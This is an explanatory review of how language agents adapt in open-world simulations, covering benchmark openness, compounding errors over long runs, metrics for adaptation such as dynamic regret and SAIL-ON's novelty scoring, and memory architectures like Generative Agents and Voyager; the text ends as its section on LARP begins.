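# How Language Agents Adapt in Open-World Simulations, and What Tests in Defined Settings Miss

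## Defined tasks, open worlds and the claim that success does not carry over

A language agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to predict text, acts in an environment and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Researchers have built language agents that repair software, operate websites, play text games and manage simulated shops. Most tests of these agents use defined settings, which have a stated goal, stable rules, a known set of actions and a clear end. An open world has many possible goals, rules the agent must discover, events it does not cause, and no fixed end. Since 2023, several papers have claimed that success in defined settings does not carry over to open worlds. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because the two kinds of setting differ in several ways at once.

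### One step of an agent

The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. The harness includes the control loop, the place where tools run, the memory store and the logic for retrying after a failure, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks.

*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of text games for testing agents and illustrates how the model, harness and game interact in a single step. The game's description gives the time as 10:30 and the objective as finding the ore. The agent is in a castle hall with one key, a lockpick lies nearby, and the armory and library adjoin the hall. The harness puts this into a prompt, together with the permitted commands and whatever it has kept from earlier steps. The model writes out some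 reasoning and then a command, "enter armory". The game engine applies its rule for entering rooms, which requires a key if the way is locked, and advances the clock by ten minutes. It also applies rules that run whatever the agent does, such as moving other characters around and having a noisy area attract an enemy. It then returns a reward and a new description, and the loop starts again.

Unless someone retrains the model during the run, it carries only the text that the harness feeds back to it from one step to the next. That text must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once.

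### The claim in 2023

In *LARP*, Yan, Li and colleagues (December 2023) proposed an architecture for game characters driven by language models. They wrote in the abstract that language agents had shown impressive problem-solving skills "within defined settings and brief timelines", and that open-world simulations need agents that adapt flexibly and keep a long-term memory. In the introduction, they named four difficulties: interpreting complex environments, remembering events over long periods, speaking in ways that fit the character and setting, and learning continuously from interaction.

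Yan and colleagues report no experiments. They offer their claim as a reason for building the architecture, and it should carry only the weight of a judgment about the models of that time. It also conflates the kind of world the agent is in ("defined settings") with how long the agent stays there ("brief timelines"). An agent might cope with a very long task under fixed rules but fail a short one whose rules it has to work out, or the other way round.

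### Where the openness sits

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, and Zhang and colleagues specify their games this way. At each moment the world is in a state *s*, and the agent picks an action *a* from those available in that state. A transition function T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state *s′*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent sees only an observation *o*, which an observation function O derives from *s′*. A reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the move.

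These symbols can describe a crossword as well as a simulated city, so the formalism alone does not show whether a world is open. It does help specify where a world is open, and six differences cover most of what the literature means by "open".

Hidden rules are part of the transition function, T, which is not explained to the agent. In the *AgentOdyssey* games, a day-night cycle makes enemies stronger and more aggressive between midnight and one in the morning and weaker between noon and one. The agent has to infer this from how often enemies attack and how much damage they do. T also covers changes the agent did not cause, since the state can change while the agent waits. Characters patrol, food grows back, and one rule gives an enemy a 50% chance of appearing near the agent at midnight.

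A rule change replaces T itself partway through a run, and neither of these does that. The day-night cycle may look like a rule change to the agent, but the clock is part of the state and T stays the same throughout. The distinction matters because an agent can master a cycle by keeping good notes, but a rule change makes those notes wrong.

Under partial observation, the observation *o* leaves out part of the state *s*. The agent in the castle hall can read that there is an armory next door, but not what is in it.

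*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (R. Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task by four things: a condition that the final state must meet, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. In a defined setting, somebody can write down all four before the run begins. In an open world, the agent may have to pursue several goals at once, or choose one itself because nobody supplied any.

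The remaining two differences concern how experimenters use an environment. Most benchmarks reset the world after each attempt, so a mistake affects only that attempt. Without a reset, an object dropped at step 89 is still there at step 169, and the consequences of a bad trade also persist. The last difference is the horizon, the number of steps an agent must take before anyone judges the result. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that the horizon is a property of the task, separate from how much text a model can read and whether the system remembers anything between sessions. Wang and colleagues caution that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record often reflects an agent's errors rather than the demands of the task.

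Zhang and colleagues compare several text environments on features that overlap with this list. ALFWorld consists of household chores described in words. Jericho is a collection of text adventures written for human players. In the version of Minecraft they include, the agent reads descriptions of the block-building game and acts by writing code.

| | ALFWorld | Jericho | Minecraft (text) | AgentOdyssey |
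|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | closed | closed | open | open |
| Action types per game | 11 | 187.2 | about 30 | configurable |
| Narrative goals per game | 1 | 1 | 0 | configurable |
| Random events | no | yes | yes | yes |
| World changes without the agent | no | no | yes | yes |
| Content may be in training data | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Typical length in steps | 50 | 100 | unlimited | configurable |

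ALFWorld is the clearest defined setting here, though even there an agent must open a closed cupboard to see what is inside. Jericho counts as closed, yet it has random events, far more kinds of action than Minecraft, and puzzles whose workings the player must discover. Minecraft looks open on nearly every row, but its rules are public, and a rule that a model learned in training is not hidden from that model. *AgentOdyssey* addresses this by generating new objects, recipes and rules, and by quizzing models about a game before play to discard games that seem familiar. But its main quests come in a fixed order with written cues, and the experiments allow at most 500 steps, so it is less open than Minecraft in goals and length.

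Environments can be open in several ways and to different degrees, and one that is very open in one way may not be open at all in another. This complicates the claim that success does not carry over. If an agent does well in ALFWorld and badly in Minecraft, the two environments differ in at least four rows of the table, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which of those differences caused the worse result.

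### The arithmetic of long runs

Length is the one difference whose effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the run. It then completes N steps with probability *p*^N. At 99% per step, the chance of an error-free run is 60.5% over 50 steps, the typical length in ALFWorld, and 0.66% over 500 steps.

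Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The length H at which the success rate drops to *s* is

H = ln *s* / ln *p*

With *s* at one half, an agent that is right on 99% of steps has even odds of success over 69 steps, and one that is right on 99.9% has even odds over 693. The two agents look almost the same on a test of single steps. This is perhaps the simplest way a short test can mislead, and it can happen without hidden rules or wandering enemies.

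The formula assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction, and real agents break both assumptions. When accuracy changes during a task, it tends to fall. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the comparison, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a set share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Because the researchers controlled the error rate, this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

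Evidence from ordinary agent tasks is weaker. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) pools long runs and finds that average accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, with few recoveries after a first mistake. The study is observational, so harder tasks may account for some of the drop. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 episodes from ten models, reports that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of short tasks, which implies about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. The averages over all ten models fit this pattern less well. The models solved 76.3% of short tasks, which implies 34% on long ones, but they solved 50.5% of long tasks and 52.1% of very long ones. Averages over such different models are a rough guide, but compounding errors would not make success level off at about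 half.

Repair is probably the reason, or part of it. An agent that notices and fixes a mistake can still complete the run, so *p*^N overstates its risk of failure, sometimes enormously. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05 or recovers with probability *r*. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have not failed when *r* is zero, compared with about 60% when *r* is 0.25, even though the error rate is the same. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show that the rate of recovery can matter as much as the rate of error over a long run.

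Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures reveal little about how often agents recover in general, because a sample of failed runs leaves out every run that an agent rescued. The paper also cites earlier work that did include successes, on a coding agent running GPT-4. Its file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, and still succeeded 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

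Another reason not to rely on the formula in open worlds is that it assumes each step is right or wrong. When the rules are hidden, an agent's most useful action may be to try a door that turns out to be locked. Such an action, taken to learn how the environment works rather than to gain reward directly, is called a probe, and a count of errors would score it as a failure. On the other hand, a world without resets contains more mistakes that no later step can undo.

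### The claim since 2025, and the rival view

By 2025 the claim had become largely a criticism of tests. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on multi-agent simulations, argues that predefined tasks, closed environments and narrow metrics cannot capture how societies work. It calls for scenarios that keep changing, agents and environments that reshape each other, and agent designs that allow roles and norms to shift, and it treats unpredictability as something to design for. It predicts that within a decade open-ended simulations will overtake static benchmarks as the leading testbed for adaptive AI. The main text contains no experiment. It is also unclear how to score such simulations, because if an agent should be able to "outgrow task definitions", a poor result may be hard to tell from an interesting one.

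*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "utility gap" in which agents with high benchmark scores often fail to adapt over the long term, to fit themselves to a user, or to reuse skills in open-ended environments. It groups ALFWorld, Jericho and the software benchmark SWE-bench as tests that reset after each episode and so never require an agent to carry knowledge forward. That description of the tests seems right, but it does not establish the claim about agents, because a test that never requires accumulated knowledge cannot show whether an agent has it. Evidence that agents lack it would have to come from seeing them fail at tasks where accumulated knowledge helps.

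Chen, Wang and Qu shift the emphasis to task length. They use "horizon gap" to mean that a model may handle any single step well while the whole system, model and harness together, still cannot reliably complete a long task. Much of their evidence comes from software engineering, where the goal is stated and a test suite marks the end, so a horizon gap could exist even in a closed world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which uses "open-world" for long and messy real tasks, argues that benchmarks can overestimate and underestimate progress at the same time.

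The rival view is that open worlds are not special, and that the gap mostly reflects weak models or poor harnesses. Weak models are a strong explanation for failures on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept their running totals correct for many more turns, and that the best reasoning model of 2025 could execute over 2,100 steps in a single turn. They also cite measurements by the evaluation group METR, in which the length of software task that leading models complete half the time doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a 2023 claim about "brief timelines" soon becomes outdated. However, none of this evidence involves hidden rules, so it addresses only the part of Yan and colleagues' claim that concerns task length.

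Some failures that look like a model's inability to adapt are caused by the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes one model, Kimi K3, attempting the same image-editing task under two harnesses and hitting the same bug, which made the editing program hang. One harness cut the command off after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and the model diagnosed the problem and finished the task. The other had no time limit, so the model received nothing more until the run ended at its 40-minute deadline. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports that a weak harness can make a capable model stop working in twelve-hour runs.

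*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) supports the rival view. Methods that revise the harness automatically did little for agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and were often less effective than just using more computation. On two long games unlike the agents' usual tasks, the same methods brought clear gains. So part of the trouble in unfamiliar worlds is an engineering problem that people can fix. But the result also fits the original claim rather well, since evidently nobody could tell from a good score on Terminal-Bench whether the harness was fit for an unfamiliar game.

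It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the harness. Chen, Wang and Qu call this the most consequential open measurement problem in the field, and as of July 2026 they had found no controlled comparison in their corpus that would settle it. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which appeared that October, tests combinations of models and harnesses on matched tasks. The ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark, which suggests that the split between model and harness is not fixed.

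## What counts as adaptation and how it can be scored

We need a way to measure adaptation before we can tell how much of an agent's failure to adapt comes from the model and how much from the harness. Adaptation here means a change in behaviour, caused by experience in an environment, that improves later results in that environment. A good score alone does not show that an agent has adapted, because it can do well in a changing world for other reasons.

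An agent may do well without adapting. It may already know the rules. It may generalise, which means handling a new situation correctly the first time by applying something it learned elsewhere. It may be robust, meaning its old behaviour still works after the world changes. Or the world may have become easier, for example because a character told the agent where to find the ore, in which case a newcomer would have improved just as much. Any of these might satisfy somebody who only wants a simulated shop to stay solvent, but they are poor guides to how the agent will cope with a change it neither knew about nor happened to be ready for.

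### Three test cases

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a toolkit for changing the rules of small grid worlds partway through a run. In its main example, a yellow key opens the door to the goal at first, but then the rule changes without notice and only a blue key works.

Suppose an agent saw the game's code in training and knows when the keys will swap. It moves from yellow to blue at the right step, and its score never falls. Its behaviour changed and its results benefited, but the change came from prior knowledge, not from experience in the room. This problem does arise with language models. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes giving Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles made of grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model named the colours that the ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence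 that the model had seen such puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much that helped the model solve any particular one.

Suppose an agent always tries the yellow key and then the blue one. It gets through the door both before and after the swap, though after the swap it wastes one attempt each time. This agent is robust. It would be adapting if, after a few failures, it began to try the blue key first. The useful test for adaptation is whether the agent acts differently in the same situation because of what happened to it earlier. Asking whether "the policy" changed does not help, because a language model's weights usually stay fixed throughout a run.

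A third agent writes "the blue key opens the door now" in its notes but keeps picking up the yellow one. It has learned something but has not adapted. It needs to use its notes better rather than explore more. This is one reason to score knowledge and action separately. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does so by asking agents what the rule is as well as grading their choices.

Experience "improves later results" if the agent does better than it would have done without that experience. The agent's earlier score is often a bad substitute for this baseline, because the task can change. If the door starts to need two keys, even a perfect agent will take longer than before.

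### Scoring a whole run

The simplest measure is the learning curve, which plots results against steps or episodes. Unlike a final score, it shows when improvement happened. However, averaging over many runs can make sudden discoveries at different times look like gradual learning.

Regret turns the curve into a single number by comparing the agent with some ideal. Static regret uses the best single policy for the whole run as the ideal. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) rejects this for changing worlds, where the best policy may itself change, and uses dynamic regret. In the step-by-step form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives, dynamic regret over T steps is the expected value of

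Σ [ r(*s*ₜ, *a*\*ₜ) − r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ], summed from *t* = 1 to T

where *a*ₜ is the action the agent took in state *s*ₜ, and *a*\*ₜ is the action that the best policy for the world as it stands at that moment would take.

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at each of 100 steps. Lever A gives a reward of 1 per pull for the first 50 steps and nothing afterward, while lever B gives nothing for the first 50 steps and 1 per pull afterward. An agent that always pulls A earns 50. Its static regret is zero because no fixed choice earns more, but its dynamic regret is 50 because switching to B at step 51 would earn 100. An agent that starts with A and needs ten steps to notice the change and switch earns 90, so its dynamic regret is 10.

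No learner can keep up with a world that changes completely at every step. Theorists therefore state their guarantees in terms of a variation budget, which caps the summed distance between successive versions of the world. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) examines how slowly a learner can make its regret grow under the worst sequence of changes within that budget.

Dynamic regret probably comes closest to what people mean by keeping up with a changing world, but it is hard to use in an open one because it requires knowing the best action at every moment. That is feasible for a task with two levers but not for a simulated city. The step-by-step form also has a flaw when the environment never resets. It compares each action with the best one available from the agent's current state, so an agent that has permanently lost its only key may incur no further regret, because no available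 action would earn anything. Comparing the returns of whole episodes, as the 2026 control paper does, avoids this problem where episodes exist. Total regret can also be the same for an agent that learned slowly and one that learned quickly but then failed to notice a change.

### Drop and recovery

To see the response to a rule change, researchers look at the curve on either side of it. Suppose an agent scores 60 before the change, 33 just after it and 50 at the end of the run. Then:

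- drop = before − just after = 60 − 33 = 27
- share recovered = (end − just after) / drop = 17 / 27 = 63%
- remaining gap = before − end = 60 − 50 = 10

*NovelGym* (2024), another environment for testing agents on unexpected changes, defines the impact of a change by the same subtraction used here to calculate the drop. These numbers are simple to compute but can easily be misread, as three more invented agents show.

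| Agent | Before | Just after | End | Drop | Share recovered | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, then partly relearned | 60 | 33 | 50 | 27 | 63% | 10 |
| Learned a little | 20 | 15 | 19 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| Never learned | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Fixed policy that still works | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

If random play scores 10, the agent that never learned was playing at random before the change and still is, so its score does not drop. It matches the skilled agent with the robust policy in the three right-hand columns, and neither of them adapted. The agent that learned a little beats the first agent in all three columns, although its score is lower throughout. In practice, the weakest models in *AdaExploreBench* showed no significant drop because they were already near the random baseline. A drop therefore means little without the score before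 the change and the score of random play.

The measured drop also depends on how soon after the change the experimenter takes the first reading. Balloch and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps and then swapped the keys. With further learning switched off, the agent scored only about 0.05, while a random agent always scored zero. After one episode of further training it scored 0.22, and about 300,000 steps later it settled near 0.8. An experimenter who took the first reading after that one episode would have underestimated the drop, because the agent had already begun to recover.

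The old score may also no longer be the right target. Balloch and colleagues distinguish changes that make the best solution longer, shorter or no different in length. If the best possible score after the change is 52, the agent that climbed from 33 to 50 recovered 17 of an available 19 points, or 89%. A shortcut makes the old score too low a target. If the door is no longer locked, an agent that still fetches the key shows no drop in score but misses an easy gain, which dynamic regret would capture.

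Measuring recovery time requires defining when an agent has recovered. Balloch and colleagues count the interactions until performance converges, but an agent can also converge quickly on a poor result. A fixed target, such as 90% of the earlier score, avoids that problem, but some runs never reach it. Leaving those runs out of the average would make methods that fail more often look faster.

### How SAIL-ON measured novelty

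Most of these problems came up before language agents existed in their present form. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) from 2019 to 2023. *NovPhy* (2023), a physics testbed, gives the programme's definition of novelty as situations that violate assumptions, stated or not, in an agent's model of the world. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes ten teams that designed agents and six that evaluated them, with a firewall between the two groups so that designers could not prepare for the novelties. By the end of the programme, every agent had to handle eight types of novelty, from new objects to new goals, in several domains. The paper includes a chess example in which a new rule returns captured pieces to the board after a delay.

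A trial began with ordinary instances of a task, such as games of Monopoly. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a change and kept it for the rest of the trial. They scored the agent's detection of the change separately from its response. As a baseline, they ran the same trial with a strong conventional agent that had no means of adapting.

A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent reported a change after it happened and never before. The evaluators also recorded the delay and the share of trials with a false alarm. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) shows why ordinary accuracy would be inadequate. The researchers gave two agents levels of the game Angry Birds, with 10 to 20 normal levels and then 100 changed ones in each trial. One agent failed to detect a certain change correctly in any of 50 trials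 and had an accuracy of 0.16. The other correctly detected a different change in 54% of trials, but its accuracy was only 0.14 because it took about 53 levels on average to notice the change, and each of those levels counted as an error.

For response, Holder and colleagues give two formulas, where P is average performance:

- novelty reaction performance = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)
- performance task improvement = P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)]

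If the baseline scores 60 before the change and 33 after it, an agent that scores 50 after the change gets 0.83 on the first formula and 0.60 on the second. On the second formula, 0.5 is a tie. The second formula measures adaptation better because it compares both agents in the same changed world. Pinto and colleagues, who wrote both comparisons as shares, found that after one change to Angry Birds, an agent scored only 0.12 against the baseline's earlier performance but 0.74 against the baseline's performance on the same changed levels. The change had made the game much harder, and the agent handled it far better than the baseline did.

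Pinto and colleagues conclude that this agent had adapted, which seems too strong. When they compared its last ten changed levels with its first ten, it scored 0.50, meaning no improvement. They acknowledge that such a result can mean that an agent adjusted at once or that it never adjusted. An agent whose fixed way of playing happened to suit the new physics would produce the same pair of numbers. On a different change, another agent only tied with the baseline at the end but improved slightly over the changed levels (0.53, a statistically significant difference). The second agent performed less well, but its improvement is better evidence of learning.

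How well an agent detected a change was only loosely connected to how well it responded. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) evaluates a Monopoly agent in trials of 100 games against three opponents. The agent won 76% of games when nothing was changed. In one category of changes graded hard, its detection accuracy was 32% and it won 82% of games. In another, its detection accuracy was 48%, but it won only 29%. Some changes evidently matter little to a given way of playing. Holder and colleagues draw the same lesson from the whole programme, and add that being able to characterise a change did not significantly help agents adapt to it. An agent's correct description of a new rule is therefore weak evidence that it will play well under that rule.

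SAIL-ON's protocol carries over to language agents fairly well, with two reservations. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know each trial contains a single change, a large hint that they would not have in an open world. The programme also found no clear way to determine in advance how difficult a task is. In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) propose defining the difficulty of a change by how much harder it makes the familiar task. This at least puts different changes on one scale, but a high score on an easy change still doesn't show how an agent would handle hard ones.

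### Transfer between tasks

SAIL-ON judged an agent only on the world it was currently in. Research on continual learning, in which a system learns a series of tasks, also asks what happens to the earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test a system on all T tasks after it finishes each one. Write R(*i*, *j*) for its accuracy on task *j* after learning task *i*, and *b*(*j*) for its accuracy on task *j* before any training. Then:

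- backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of R(T, *i*) − R(*i*, *i*)
- forward transfer = average over later tasks of R(*i* − 1, *i*) − *b*(*i*)

Negative backward transfer means that a model has forgotten some of what it learned on earlier tasks. On 20 tasks of recognising rotated digits, an ordinary network that saw each example once scored −0.08, meaning its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of eight percentage points. When it went over each task five times, the extra practice on the current task made the forgetting much worse, and the score dropped to −0.40.

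Forward transfer in this form measures performance on a task before the system has trained on it, which is generalisation in the terms used above. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead compares the system's accuracy after training on a new task with the accuracy of a separate model trained only on that task. This shows whether training on earlier tasks helped the system learn the new one.

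For a language agent, "training" usually means playing while saving notes and skills. Experimenters need to freeze those notes and skills during tests, or the agent will keep training. Forgetting is also not necessarily bad. If yellow keys have stopped working for good, an agent should stop using what it knew about them. It should keep that knowledge somewhere if the old rule may return, and backward transfer is informative only in that case.

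Combining transfer and recovery in one set of scores has proved difficult. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) presents five measures from another DARPA programme, including both kinds of transfer and comparisons with a system trained on a single task. It reports a failed attempt to add a measure of recovery after a drop in performance.

### Efficiency of acquiring skill

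All of these measures can reward an agent that arrives knowing a great deal or consumes an enormous amount of experience. François Chollet, later a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, addressed this in 2019 by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, the definition averages over a range of tasks the quantity

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

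Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the information it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the experience does not show what to do. If two agents reach the same skill level, the one that started with less knowledge and took in less information scores higher.

Chollet defined these terms with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general procedure can compute that length, and nobody can list everything a large language model knew beforehand, so the definition works better as a guide to designing tests than as a formula. *ARC-AGI-3* tries to limit priors by using unfamiliar games without words or cultural symbols, and it estimates experience by counting the actions an agent takes on first contact with a game, relative to people. It does not count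 reasoning or tool calls that leave the game unchanged, so an agent can think at great length without becoming less efficient on this measure.

### Controls

A score has to be compared with scores from other runs before it can count as evidence of adaptation. The table continues the invented example, in which the agent's score fell from 60 to 33 and ended at 50.

| Run | Score at the end |
|---|---|
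| Agent with the rule change | 50 |
| Same agent, no rule change | 66 |
| Same agent without memory, with the rule change | 36 |
| Fresh agent started at the change | 56 |

Without the change, the agent would have kept improving to 66, so the change lowered its final score by 16 points, more than the remaining gap of 10 points. The run without a change also shows any decline caused by something other than the rules, such as a context window filling up with old text.

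The agent without memory rose from 33 to 36, perhaps because later parts of the game were easier, so 14 of the 17 recovered points depend on remembering what happened. This control separates adaptation from robustness, and it would have helped with the Angry Birds result. Language agents complicate it because they may remember through their context window, their notes and their store of skills, and removing only one of these leaves the others working. In a world without episodes, the experimenter also has to decide how much recent text the agent may keep, since it could hardly act with none.

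The fresh agent ended at 56, ahead of the experienced one, so in this example the old knowledge hurt performance. If the fresh agent had ended at 40, the old knowledge would have helped. In a world that does not reset, the fresh agent must take over the experienced agent's position, money and possessions, or the comparison cannot separate the effect of what an agent knows from the effect of what it owns.

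Repeated runs with different random seeds show whether such differences are likely to be due to chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 between runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 7. A gap of 10 between two such averages is roughly one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. With 25 runs in each average, the same gap is more than two standard errors. The SAIL-ON evaluators also varied when the change occurred, and Pinto and colleagues reset the agent after each trial so that nothing it had learned carried over to the next.

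A human baseline shows that the change can be learned from the information available. Without one, a low score may only mean that the test is unfair. The people tested must also be new to the task. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), an agent's first run at a game is compared only with a player's first run, because later runs measure memory of the game. ARC Prize admitted that some players might have practised anonymously before logging in, and decided not to use that data for official scoring.

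Finally, evaluators have to report the budget in actions, model output, time and money. An agent allowed ten times as many steps after a change gets ten times as many chances to find the new rule by luck. Fixing only the number of steps is not enough, since one agent may write a few words per step while another may run long calculations before it moves.

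## Architectures proposed for open-world agents

An agent carries forward only what its harness feeds back to it, so most architectures for open worlds are designed to store and retrieve experience. Their terms come from psychology. Episodic memory stores events, such as an attack at midnight. Semantic memory stores facts, such as enemies being stronger at midnight. Procedural memory stores ways of doing things, such as a program for crafting a pickaxe. Huang and colleagues collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025, but three designs from 2023 already contain most of the basic mechanisms.

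### Generative Agents: scored memories and reflection

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated small town with 25 characters run by GPT-3.5. Each character starts with a paragraph about its job and relationships. From then on, the harness adds whatever the character perceives to a memory stream, a list of short sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty", each stored with the times it was created and last used.

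The stream soon outgrows the context window, so the harness scores every entry against the current situation and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. The score adds three numbers:

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the entry.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the entry is created. Cleaning a room gets 2, and asking out a crush gets 8.
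- Relevance is the similarity between the entry and the current query. The harness computes it from embeddings, lists of numbers that come out alike for texts with similar meanings.

The harness rescales each number to between 0 and 1 and weights all three equally. Recency falls only from 1 to about 0.79 over the two game days of the experiment, but rescaling widens that range so that the stalest entry gets 0 and the freshest gets 1. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

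The retrieval score doesn't account for whether a memory is still true. If a door that used to need a yellow key now needs a blue one, the old and new memories are about equally relevant, and only recency is likely to separate them. But retrieving the old memory makes it count as recent again.

Reflection produces more general memories. It runs when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The harness gives the model the latest 100 entries and prompts it for three high-level questions that those entries could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, prompts the model for insights and the entries that support them, and stores the insights in the stream. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. The researchers asked a student called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with. With only raw observations, he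 chose a dorm neighbour he often passed, but with reflections he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The model also outlines a plan for each day, divides it into hours and then minutes, and revises it when an event requires a reaction. Without a plan, the agent Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00 and again at 12:30 and 1:00.

To test these parts, Park and colleagues ran the full system for two game days and then interviewed the characters, in some versions blocking access to certain kinds of memory. A hundred people ranked the answers by believability. On a scale similar to chess ratings, the full system scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 with no access to the stream. Answers by crowdworkers playing the characters scored 22.95.

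This is good evidence that stored memories made the answers more believable. It is weak evidence of how the characters would have behaved without reflection, because the researchers interviewed every version about the same two days, which the full system had produced. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that removing reflection made behaviour degenerate within 48 simulated hours, but the original researchers never ran a simulation without reflection.

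Believability also differs from adaptation. Some characters learned about a nearby bar and began having lunch there instead of at the cafe. The researchers counted this as a possible loss of believability, although the characters were acting on what they had learned.

### Voyager: skills stored as code

Voyager was built to make progress in a world, not to seem human. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing JavaScript programs, with the overall aim of "discovering as many diverse things as possible". One cycle works like this:

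1. GPT-4 reads the character's inventory, surroundings, health and past successes and failures, and proposes a task that should be within reach. This is the automatic curriculum.
2. The harness searches the skill library for the five stored programs most relevant to the task.
3. GPT-4 writes a program, which can call those skills. The harness runs it and returns any programming errors and messages from the game, for example that the character needs two more planks.
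4. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. GPT-4 then revises the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
5. If the program passes the check, the harness stores it under an embedding of its description.

The curriculum sometimes set tasks that required a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and the check sometimes failed to count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Missing a success in this way wastes time. The check could also wrongly pass a faulty program, which would then enter the library for later skills to build on.

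Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. The table shows how many rounds each agent needed to reach successive tool levels, averaged over its successful runs out of three.

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
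| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run) |

The paper's best-known figure is that Voyager unlocked milestones up to 15.3 times faster. This figure comes from the first column, where AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, needed 92 rounds to make wooden tools and Voyager needed 6. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* wrongly attributes this difference to the skill library. Voyager needed only 7 rounds without the library.

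The library mattered more later on, when the agent's discoveries tended to level off without it. The researchers also moved the character to a new world with an empty inventory and set four new tasks. Voyager needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds per task with its library and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT failed all 12 of its attempts without Voyager's library but succeeded in 4 of 12 with it. This is the better evidence for stored skills, since they helped in a different world and even helped a different agent.

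Other parts of Voyager had larger effects on the number of items found. Replacing the curriculum with random tasks cut it by 93%, and removing the self-check cut it by 73%. With GPT-4 writing the code, the agent found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. Much of Voyager's success therefore came from GPT-4, including its existing knowledge of Minecraft and of a sensible order in which to try things. That knowledge would be less useful in a world with unfamiliar rules, which is one reason to test Voyager-style retrieval in generated games, as *AgentOdyssey* does. Some later harnesses have the model write the rules of the world as code, as well as its own routines.

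### LARP: a combined design for game characters

Yan and colleagues bring memory scoring, reflection and learned skills together in LARP, a design for game characters that should stay in role.

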